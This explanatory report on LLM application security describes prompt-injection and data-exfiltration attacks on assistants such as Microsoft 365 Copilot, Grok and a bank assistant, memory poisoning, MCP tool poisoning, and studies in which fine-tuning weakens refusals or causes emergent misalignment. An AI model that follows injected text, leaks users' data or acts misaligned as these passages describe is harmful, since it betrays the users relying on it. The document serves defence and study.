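These were demonstrations on models from 2023, and the paper gives no success rates for them. Some attacks were also fragile. Text planted in a software package could influence GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, but it had much less effect inside larger projects. The demonstrations show that each kind of harm was possible, and researchers have since found several of these harms in commercial products.

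### What an attacker needs to steal data

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can write, and has some way to send data out.

The shop's assistant could meet all three. It looks up orders and reads reviews. If its chat window also loads images from any web address, the customer's home address can leak as part of an image's address. The shopkeeper can break the chain by removing any one of the three conditions:

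| What the shop removes | What a malicious review could still do with her data | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The order lookup | Send out whatever the customer has typed into the chat | Answers about orders |
| Reviews and all other text by strangers | Nothing, because the review never reaches the model | Answers about what other buyers thought |
| Image loading and every other route to an outside address | Make the assistant show the customer her own address | Very little |

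The last column probably explains how companies tend to repair these flaws. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The assistant could still read private data and strangers' text, which is what its users wanted.

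It is hard to find every route by which data can leave. Willison considers the possibilities "almost limitless", since any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. The first row of the table has a similar weakness, because an assistant with no database can still ask the customer questions, as Bing Chat did with the supposed journalist.

Users can also combine the three conditions by connecting an assistant to tools from different suppliers. Sometimes a single connector meets all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI assistants, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where others could see them.

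The three conditions make theft possible, but the model still has to follow the attacker's text. The best models of late 2026 resist most attempts to make them follow it, so Willison's 2025 claim that an attacker can "easily" do this is too strong for them. But an attacker can try many times, and one major product was still vulnerable to such attacks in November 2026.

### EchoLeak and its successors

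Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their work emails, Teams chats and company files. In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in it and named the flaw EchoLeak (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single email from an outsider was enough to extract internal data, even though Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections. The data within Copilot's reach included emails, chats, and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services (TechRepublic, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*).

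The permission system restricted Copilot to what the employee was allowed to read. The failure came afterwards, when text from outside the company influenced what Copilot did with data from inside it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM scope violation". The equivalent in the shop would be a review affecting what happens to an order record, even though the reviewer has no right to see the record and never asks the order system for it.

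GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, records two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ mainly because only Microsoft counted the flaw as affecting something beyond the vulnerable component. Under the standard scoring system, that depends on whether an attack crosses from one security authority to another, which is hard to determine for a model that reads an outsider's email and a confidential file in the same context.

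Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Similar flaws kept appearing after EchoLeak. GCVE (2026) lists another Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability in a March 2026 entry, which Microsoft described in the same words as EchoLeak. The Next Web sees a pattern in EchoLeak and two later flaws, Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot and SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. The two later flaws required the victim to click a link.

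On 3 December 2026, the team that had discovered EchoLeak, now working as Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, one year on. All three begin with an email that the victim needn't open (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). The data gets out through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and, in the third, code that Copilot ran in an environment whose documented block on outgoing traffic failed (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

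Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in complaining that "too little progress has been made." But Microsoft did fix all three flaws, and the list of exits supports the complaint. Closing one exit stops the reported attack, but a product that displays images, saves files and runs code has several others, and each new feature may add one.

### The disclosures of August 2026

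CoSnitch, a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, exposed more personal information than business information. According to *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), a government alert from Sri Lanka CERT, an attacker could obtain emails, calendar entries, names and summaries of stored files, earlier conversations with Copilot, and facts Copilot had saved about the user. The emails, calendar and files were at risk only if the user had connected those services to Copilot.

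The victim had to open a malicious link, and Copilot then carried out a request in the link as though the user had typed it. This failure differs from EchoLeak, where the attacker's text arrived as retrieved content, and resembles the forged conversation histories that Kaya and colleagues found in shop chatbots. A model that ranks its sources perfectly would still follow the request, because the application presents the attacker's text as the user's. The application should never run a request from a link without the user's agreement, and ordinary code can enforce that.

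Microsoft's advisory, published on 18 August, rates the vulnerability 8.8 out of 10. It states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the vulnerability and that nobody had exploited it, but it doesn't describe the fix.

Two days later, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) covered a flaw in Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI. When a user asked Grok to summarize a web page containing the attacker's text, Grok sent the user's chats and other personal information to an address the attacker controlled. All three of Willison's conditions were present. Grok was already on his list for a flaw from December 2024.

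The finders reported these flaws privately, and the companies took months to respond:

| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Use the assistant as usual | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt (consumer Copilot) | Click a link | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Click a link | December 2025 | August 2026 |
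| Grok flaw | Ask for a summary of a web page | June 2026 | Still leaking data in August 2026 |

Users could do little in the meantime except disconnect their email and files, and they had no way of knowing that they should.

### When nothing has to leave the system

Blocking every way for data to leave the assistant wouldn't protect the lantern customer from bad advice. If a review gets the assistant to recommend a dangerous way of repairing the lantern, the harm is done once she reads the answer. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated this kind of attack by making Bing Chat give false summaries of search results and slant its answers to suit a reader's politics. They suggest that users may be slow to notice because the answers sound authoritative and cite sources.

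The tests by McCauley and colleagues suggest that models are worse at resisting instructions to misreport what they have read than at resisting more drastic commands. A false summary is also harder for a monitoring system to catch, because summarizing is part of the assistant's normal work and involves no unusual tool calls.

An attacker can use the same trust to obtain passwords. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report a test of this at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The researchers, from the security company Blue41, sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions into the description of the transfer. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description too. It then showed the customer a request to log in again that appeared to come from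 the bank.

This message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, whereas a phishing email has to imitate the bank. At two cents each, transfers to 10,000 customers would cost €200. But unlike someone who plants text in a web page or a review, the attacker would need the customers' account numbers and would leave a record of the paying account.

Like a shop review, the description brought a stranger's text into the assistant's context, even though it was stored in the bank's own transaction records. Bunq's prompt injection filters caught crude attempts but missed this one because the text looked much like an ordinary payment description when read on its own. It became dangerous only in combination with the assistant's task and the rest of the context, which a filter that reads one description at a time can't take into account.

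Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with Bunq: passing fewer untrusted fields to the assistant, marking data clearly as data, restricting the links it can show, and watching for unusual replies. They later confirmed with Bunq that the measures the bank had put in place worked. They advise leaving out the transfer description whenever a question doesn't need it. That would protect a customer who asks for her balance, but it would be less helpful when she asks what her recent payments were for.

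Restricting the links an assistant can show helps protect against phishing, in which the customer, rather than the assistant, sends the password by typing it into the attacker's page. If the assistant can show only links to the bank's own site, the attacker has to persuade her to go elsewhere without a link, or to type the password into the chat and hope that the assistant can pass it on. False advice requires neither a link nor a password, so restricting outgoing data doesn't prevent it.

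### Text that stays

Most of these attacks need the attacker's text to be in the context when the user asks a question. The text can reach many more conversations if the application stores it.

The shop's review index is a knowledge base, a store of documents that every customer's questions draw on. A rough estimate of the number of conversations a malicious review affects is

$$N = q \times d \times r \times p$$

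In this formula, $q$ is the number of questions about the lantern each day, $d$ is the number of days the review stays in the index, $r$ is the share of those questions for which the search returns the review, and $p$ is the share of those cases in which the model follows it. Suppose customers ask 20 questions a day, the search returns the review for half of them, and the model follows it 2 percent of the time. After 90 days, the review has affected about 18 conversations. These figures are invented, and $p$ is an average over many possible reviews, but under the formula, removing a malicious review in half the time protects as many customers as halving $p$.

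The review can be removed quickly only if someone notices it, and most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied didn't show the shopkeeper which passages the chatbot had retrieved. Deleting the review from the website may not be enough, because the chatbot reads the copy in its index, which remains until the plugin next collects the site's text.

Many assistants have a saved memory, which keeps notes about a user between conversations so that she doesn't have to repeat her preferences. A malicious note there affects only that user, but it can influence conversations unrelated to the page it came from.

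Greshake and colleagues showed the basic mechanism in their mock application. An injection made the assistant save part of the attacker's instructions as a note. The researchers then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. Reading the note put the instructions back into the context, and the assistant followed them again. These instructions only made it talk like a pirate, but an attacker could have used others. An injection doesn't always have to make the assistant save anything, since some memory tools of the time stored whole conversations automatically, including any documents the assistant had retrieved.

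The same problem appeared in a product people were using, Microsoft Copilot. One of the CoSnitch flaws let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Varonis, which found the flaw, warned that these instructions remain even after the user changes their password, ends all sessions and re-registers their devices, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports. Those steps usually shut out an intruder who has stolen a login, but they don't help here because the attacker isn't logged in and Copilot reads the planted instructions during the user's own sessions.

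Varonis also described the entries as lasting forever, which is an exaggeration. Sri Lanka CERT advises users to periodically review Copilot's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That works if the user knows to look and can tell a planted memory from a real one.

The application may also save the note without recording where it came from. On the web page, the instructions were plainly a stranger's text. If the application later adds them to the context under a heading such as "the user's preferences", the model receives them with the user's authority, and training it to distrust web pages no longer helps. The attacker can meanwhile take the page down, so an investigator finds a strange preference and no sign of who wrote it. An application can avoid this by recording the source of each note and continuing to treat notes derived from web pages as outside text, however long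 they have been in memory.

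## Does fine-tuning a model for one task weaken its safeguards?

Suppose the shopkeeper fine-tunes the assistant's model on two years of customer chats, so that it answers in the shop's own style. Unlike a new system prompt or a retrieved review, fine-tuning changes the model's own parameters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as a search for the change in parameters $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

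$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each of the $m$ training examples has a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the developer wants. Training makes those answers more probable, but the formula has no term for preserving behavior the provider trained into $\theta$, such as refusing to help with a crime. The provider ran its safety tests on $\theta$, so the results may not hold for $\theta + \Delta\theta$.

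Whether fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards depends on the safeguard. The evidence differs for refusals of harmful requests, which instructions take priority, the privacy of the training data, and behaviour on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

### Refusing harmful requests

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 330 requests that providers' usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to grade the responses. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent after training on Dolly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent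 with Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with Dolly.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For most versions they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Compliance with a set of 288 harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

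The type of data mattered a great deal. Alpaca weakened refusals by that much in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and a collection of coding instructions in 15. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly left compliance within a few points of where it started. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. These are the LoRA results for five of the models, each with 15 versions:

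| Model | Compliance before (%) | Versions with weakened refusals | Compliance in those versions (%) | Compliance in the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 9 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 9 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 4 | 18.1–23.6 | 1.7–15.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 10 | 11.8–47.6 | 0.3–8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 9 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |

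Training all the parameters did more damage. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B then complied with 41 to 84 percent of the harmful requests.

The shop's chats cover one narrow subject, like the medical questions, but consist of free-form helpful answers, like Alpaca. Cao and colleagues didn't test customer service data, so the shopkeeper can't assume that a narrow subject makes the training safe.

Even the finding about maths problems is in some doubt. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same maths dataset made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, although Llama-3.1-8B had still refused harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' tests. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the conflicting results. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a training method designed to preserve refusals, which kept the models much safer and still allowed them to do well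 at maths.

Fine-tuned models can refuse fewer harmful requests while still distinguishing them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an original model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers were at least 97.7 percent accurate in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The change appeared later, at the last token before the answer begins, where the classifiers missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

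A developer who runs an open model may be able to use a similar classifier to flag harmful requests that the fine-tuned model no longer refuses. The developer would need to test it on real traffic first, because the classifiers did worse on requests from unfamiliar sources.

All eight models are open ones of moderate size, so the figures may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

### Ranking instructions

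A shop probably cares more about whether its model enforces a $30 refund limit than whether it refuses to help with a bank robbery. There is little direct evidence on whether ordinary task training makes a model worse at following the instruction hierarchy. The obvious experiment is to run a test such as IH-Benchmark on the same model before and after training it on something like customer chats, but published results of this kind are hard to find.

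There are reasons to expect fine-tuning to weaken the model's safeguards somewhat. Providers train the hierarchy into a model much as they train refusals, and refusals can weaken even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful. The shop's chats may also contain bad examples. If staff sometimes gave annoyed customers more than $30, the model could learn to do the same, regardless of the system prompt.

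Fine-tuning can also make a model follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably when that is its purpose, as Guo and colleagues showed with GPT-5-Mini. But *Control Illusion* (2025) reports inconsistent gains from this kind of training, even with simple constraints and tasks that closely resembled the training examples.

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it more resistant to prompt injection if it never learned to follow instructions in general. The JATMO method does this by taking a base model, trained only to continue text, and teaching it a single task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested the method on summarisation with small Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models. Injections succeeded much less often than against instruction-trained models, but some still worked, and the models that wrote better summaries tended to be easier to hijack.

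This approach might suit a tool that only summarises reviews, but it wouldn't suit the shop's assistant, which has to follow any reasonable request from a customer. The result also doesn't apply when a shopkeeper fine-tunes an ordinary chat model, because that model already follows instructions.

### Revealing the training data

An access check can protect a customer's address in the order database. If the same address appears in the training chats, the model may memorise it, and no access check applies to the memorised copy. Anyone who can talk to the assistant could then try to extract it.

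Repetition is one of the strongest influences on memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that models reproduce duplicated text much more often, and that larger models memorise more. Attackers also recover more when they supply more of the surrounding text, and asking repeatedly may reveal text that is missing from the model's most likely answer. A regular customer who gives her address in every chat with the shop is therefore at greater risk than someone who wrote once.

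The model can memorise personal details even when they appear only in the customers' messages, not in the answers it is learning to give. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied this case and concluded that small, specialised datasets may reduce the risk but don't remove it. Of the four remedies it compared, further training after fine-tuning generally gave the most consistent balance between privacy and usefulness. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, sometimes reduced leaks more but was unstable and could make the model worse at its task.

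More reassuringly, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA fine-tuning highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of memorised text. However, as in similar earlier work, the attacker starts from almost nothing and samples text from the model. That is a fair test of whether a stranger could harvest addresses in bulk, but weaker evidence of what someone could extract if they already had a particular customer's name and the date of her complaint.

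Fine-tuning can also change how much of its original training data a model leaks. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno (2025) recovered 54.9 percent of a set of extractable samples from StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing code, but only 23.5 percent after fine-tuning. Smaller models were more likely to leak the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can increase leakage from a chat model, whose training normally discourages it from reciting text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes a fine-tuned ChatGPT model that reproduced parts of New York Times articles from its earlier training.

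The simplest protection for the shop is to remove duplicates from the chats before training, along with names, addresses and order numbers. The assistant doesn't need to memorise these details, because it can look up an order when a customer asks.

### Changes in unrelated behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike weakened refusals, it can appear even when the user's question is innocent.

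In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. They trained versions of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

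Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside every misaligned model they examined, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. One explanation is that a model trained on wrong answers can learn to produce them by acting more like a character who would give them, and then acts that way in other conversations.

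The effect is much less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on secure and insecure code, to subtract any damage caused by fine-tuning itself, and repeated the training with a second random seed. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once.

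Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found large effects in smaller models. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on subjects outside the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at a rate of $r$ before training and $r'$ after, its score for that behaviour is

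$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, gives $\Delta = 0.5$. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse at general tasks. Qwen's score may be low partly because LoRA modified less of its unusual architecture.

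The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, but they used different data. Schreiber and Goldstein's main tests used insecure code, which had a weaker effect than bad advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Domingues and colleagues included many other kinds of data. They tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't have seen a change above 200 billion.

In Domingues and colleagues' study, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 6.3 percentage points on average, even where misalignment rose sharply. A developer who tests only whether the model still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss the misalignment.

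Emergent misalignment is probably a small risk for a shop whose chats are honest and accurate. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers and found almost no misalignment. Most of the datasets that cause it consist of wrong or harmful answers that researchers generated for that purpose. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause it, but training on question-and-answer pairs they generated from the same material did.

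### Checks before and after training

Some fine-tuning providers screen the training data first. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that a training job fails if the data contains too much violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. This catches some deliberate misuse, but harmless data like Alpaca would presumably pass.

Developers can also mix examples of proper refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Adding more soon stopped helping, as the rate was 19.7 percent with 500 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000. All of these rates were well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

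Stopping training early works better against emergent misalignment than against weakened refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping in time avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Refusals weaken sooner. In Cao and colleagues' runs, compliance eventually rose by 22 points, and 9 of those points had appeared after an eighth of the training.

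The remaining option is to test the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many in any category. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the model and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. Neither company lists a test of whether the model still puts the developer's instructions above the user's, or ignores instructions that appear in a review. The shopkeeper would have to test both separately, with the shop's own prompt and tools.

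Developers need to repeat safety tests after every training run, even if the data hasn't changed. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and compliance with harmful requests differed by as much as 26 points between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, raises the same concern about relying on a single result.

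Fewer developers will have a provider to test their fine-tuned models and block those that fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes the closure of its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and won't let existing ones start training jobs after 6 January 2027. Developers who move to an open model and train it on rented hardware can still run the same tests, but nobody will block the model if it fails.

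## Which suppliers and platforms must an application trust?

A shopkeeper who relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning platform has to find another supplier because OpenAI decided to close it. The camping shop's assistant depends on other companies in several more ways, and most of them affect its security:

| Supplier | What the shop relies on it for | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its safety training | An update changes how the model ranks instructions |
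| Plugin company or toolkit | Correct message roles and an unaltered conversation history | Every shop that uses the software has the same flaw |
| Tool connector | Running a tool, such as sending email, with the shop's own password | The connector copies what passes through it |
| Data service | Storing the index of product pages and reviews | Another company's documents get mixed with the shop's |
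| Hosting platform or app store | Running the assistant, or listing it for users | The platform lists harmful applications beside honest ones |

The customer has to trust all of these suppliers, usually without knowing who they are. She also has to trust the shop.

### When the developer is the attacker

*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies a shopping assistant whose developer is dishonest. The application sits between the customer and the model, so the customer sees only the application's final reply, and the model provider sees only the prompt that the application built.

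The researchers asked the assistant to compare pairs of similar products, such as two fruits or two books. The dishonest developer wanted it to favour one of them. These are the shares of replies that did so, as judged by people:

| What the developer changed | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| The customer's question, before the model received it | 62 | 99 |
| The system prompt | 97 | 100 |
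| The model's reply, by sending it back for rewriting | 83 | 80 |

The more capable model, GPT-4, gave little protection. A malicious system prompt cut its score on a truthfulness test from 81 to 12 percent, and GPT-3.5's from 70 to 27 percent. Training models to follow the instruction hierarchy better wouldn't obviously help either, because the hierarchy ranks the developer above the user, and the provider's rules can hardly forbid a shop's assistant to recommend products.

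Jiang and colleagues also tested a case in which the developer was honest but an outsider had altered the product database to make the assistant abusive. When the planted text was openly abusive, the attack worked in 78 percent of replies from GPT-3.5 and 88 percent from GPT-4. Milder text worked better (84 and 100 percent), apparently because OpenAI's safeguards caught some of the openly abusive material. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

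The paper proposes four properties that a safe application should have:

- **Integrity:** nobody can improperly alter the user's question or the model's reply on the way.
- **Source identification:** the user and the model can each verify who sent a message.
- **Attack detectability:** the system detects manipulation with high accuracy.
- **Utility preservation:** the protection doesn't stop the application from being useful.

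Jiang and colleagues designed a service called Shield, which the model's provider would run. The customer's question carries a digital signature, so the application's developer can't change it unnoticed. Shield then asks the model whether the application's additions distort the question. If they do, the model answers the original question alone. Shield checks the application's final reply in a similar way before signing it for the customer. In tests with a shopping application, Shield detected at least 99 percent of attacks with GPT-4 and between 71 and 100 percent with GPT-3.5.

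The signatures are the reliable part of this design, but they can't establish whether the product information added by the application is fair, and even an honest shop adds such information to every question. An LLM has to judge fairness by reading text from the developer it is supposed to check. The tests used the paper's own attacks, so they don't show how well Shield would work against a developer who wrote prompts to evade it.

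### What custom GPTs send to other companies

Without something like Shield, users depend on platforms to keep dishonest developers out. OpenAI's custom GPTs are the best-studied case. A GPT can include Actions, tools that send data to an outside service.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff et al., 2025) examined 119,274 GPTs collected in May 2024, mostly through unofficial directories, and the 4,592 Actions they used. Of the GPTs, 4.6 percent had Actions. Third parties, rather than the GPT's builder, supplied 82.9 percent of the Actions, so people who used a GPT with Actions because they trusted its builder were often sending data to another company they may not have heard of.

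An Action must include a plain-language description of the data it collects, because the model uses that description to fill in the request. The researchers could therefore tell what each Action collected without running it. They used GPT-4o to sort the descriptions into 145 types of data, and people who checked a sample found about 92 percent of the labels correct. Half of the Actions collected at least five types, and a fifth collected ten or more.

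In one GPT that suggested healthy recipes, the recipe Action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. But the builder had also included an advertising Action, which received everything the user typed, including details about her health. OpenAI prohibits Actions from collecting passwords and similar credentials, yet 9.1 percent of the GPTs with Actions had an Action that collected them. Most of these collected API keys, and 0.7 percent of the GPTs with Actions had one that asked for a user's ordinary password.

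Wu and colleagues then used an LLM to compare each Action's data collection with its privacy policy. Only 5.8 percent of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it.

Wei and colleagues found that 738 of 1,568 GPTs with external services (47 percent) collected users' queries. Wu and colleagues found almost the same share, 46.5 percent, in a different sample. An Action that searches for flights has to receive the search, so collecting queries is not in itself evidence of spying. Wei and colleagues found only eight GPTs that collected personal details, such as email addresses, that they didn't need for their stated purpose. The main problem is that people type more than they need to, and the service receives all of it.

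Honest developers can also be careless. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* reports that Wake Forest University researchers tested 444 iPhone apps with LLM features and found exposed credentials or another exploitable way into the app's backend in 282 of them.

### How many store apps are malicious?

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 applications from six stores over five months. They obtained the instructions for 57,317 of the applications and classified 15,996 of these (27.91 percent) as having "malicious intent".

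Hou and colleagues' definition is too broad to support the claim that more than a quarter of these apps were meant to harm people. They flagged an app if an LLM gave the app's instructions a high enough toxicity score and the instructions also contained at least two words from a list. The score and the list covered 14 categories, including sexual content, violence, profanity and gambling. The most frequent words included "intimate", "violent", "fight" and "love", so a romance or an adventure game could easily be flagged. In a later version of the paper, they report that 92.51 percent of a sample of 374 results were accurate, but that presumably means the apps contained this kind of content, and doesn't show what their makers intended.

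The total also depends heavily on which stores let outsiders read instructions:

| Store | Apps collected | Instructions obtained | Flagged, of those with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.19 |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0.00 |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.28 |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.32 |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.78 |

The sixth store, Cici, provided no instructions. FlowGPT supplied 4 percent of the apps collected but 85 percent of those flagged. Weighting each store's rate by the number of apps collected there would lower the overall rate from 27.91 percent to about 6 percent. That estimate is still rough, because the apps with readable instructions weren't a random sample and the researchers found the Character.AI apps by searching for words from their list.

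Some individual cases are much more convincing. One FlowGPT app was advertised as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained code for spreading malware. Hou and colleagues also identified 616 apps that could produce malware, phishing messages or other harmful material in response to ordinary requests, though these mostly threaten people other than their users. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) put FlowGPT's audience at more than 4 million people a month.

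The stores have changed since then. Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 suspect GPTs to OpenAI, and 1,643 had disappeared by the time they submitted the later version of their paper. In July 2024, FlowGPT dropped a feature that let developers make an app visible only to chosen users. The researchers had used it to show how someone could quietly share phishing addresses. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a new kind of ChatGPT app, which it reviews before listing in its directory. The 2024 percentages don't cover that directory. The new apps connect to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, which has its own supply problems.

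### Connectors that change after installation

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a standard way for LLM applications to find and use outside tools. A connector built to this standard, called an MCP server, may run on the developer's computer or somebody else's, and it often holds a password for the service it connects to. It also supplies the descriptions of its tools, which go into the model's context, so a malicious server could hide instructions to the model in a description. This attack is known as tool poisoning.

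Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole public MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. It listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could obtain source code for 14,353. A program searched the code for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. Programs like this raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and corrected each figure:

$$\tilde\pi_c = \frac{k_c}{n}\,\hat\rho_c$$

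Here $k_c$ is the number of servers flagged for weakness $c$, $n$ is the number scanned, and $\hat\rho_c$ is the share of the checked findings that were real. For command injection, where an attacker's input can run as a command on the server, the program flagged 152 servers, but only 17 percent of the checked findings were real. The corrected share is about 0.18 percent, a sixth of the original figure.

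| Weakness | Flagged (%) | Real when checked (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access control | 9.57 | 71 | 6.83 |
| Relies on other packages without fixing their versions | 2.96 | 93 | 2.75 |
| Passes the caller's credentials on to another service | 0.68 | 79 | 0.54 |
| Command injection | 1.06 | 17 | 0.18 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.00 | – | – |

After correction, about 7.6 percent of the servers had a serious weakness. Most of these came from careless settings, such as accepting connections from any address.

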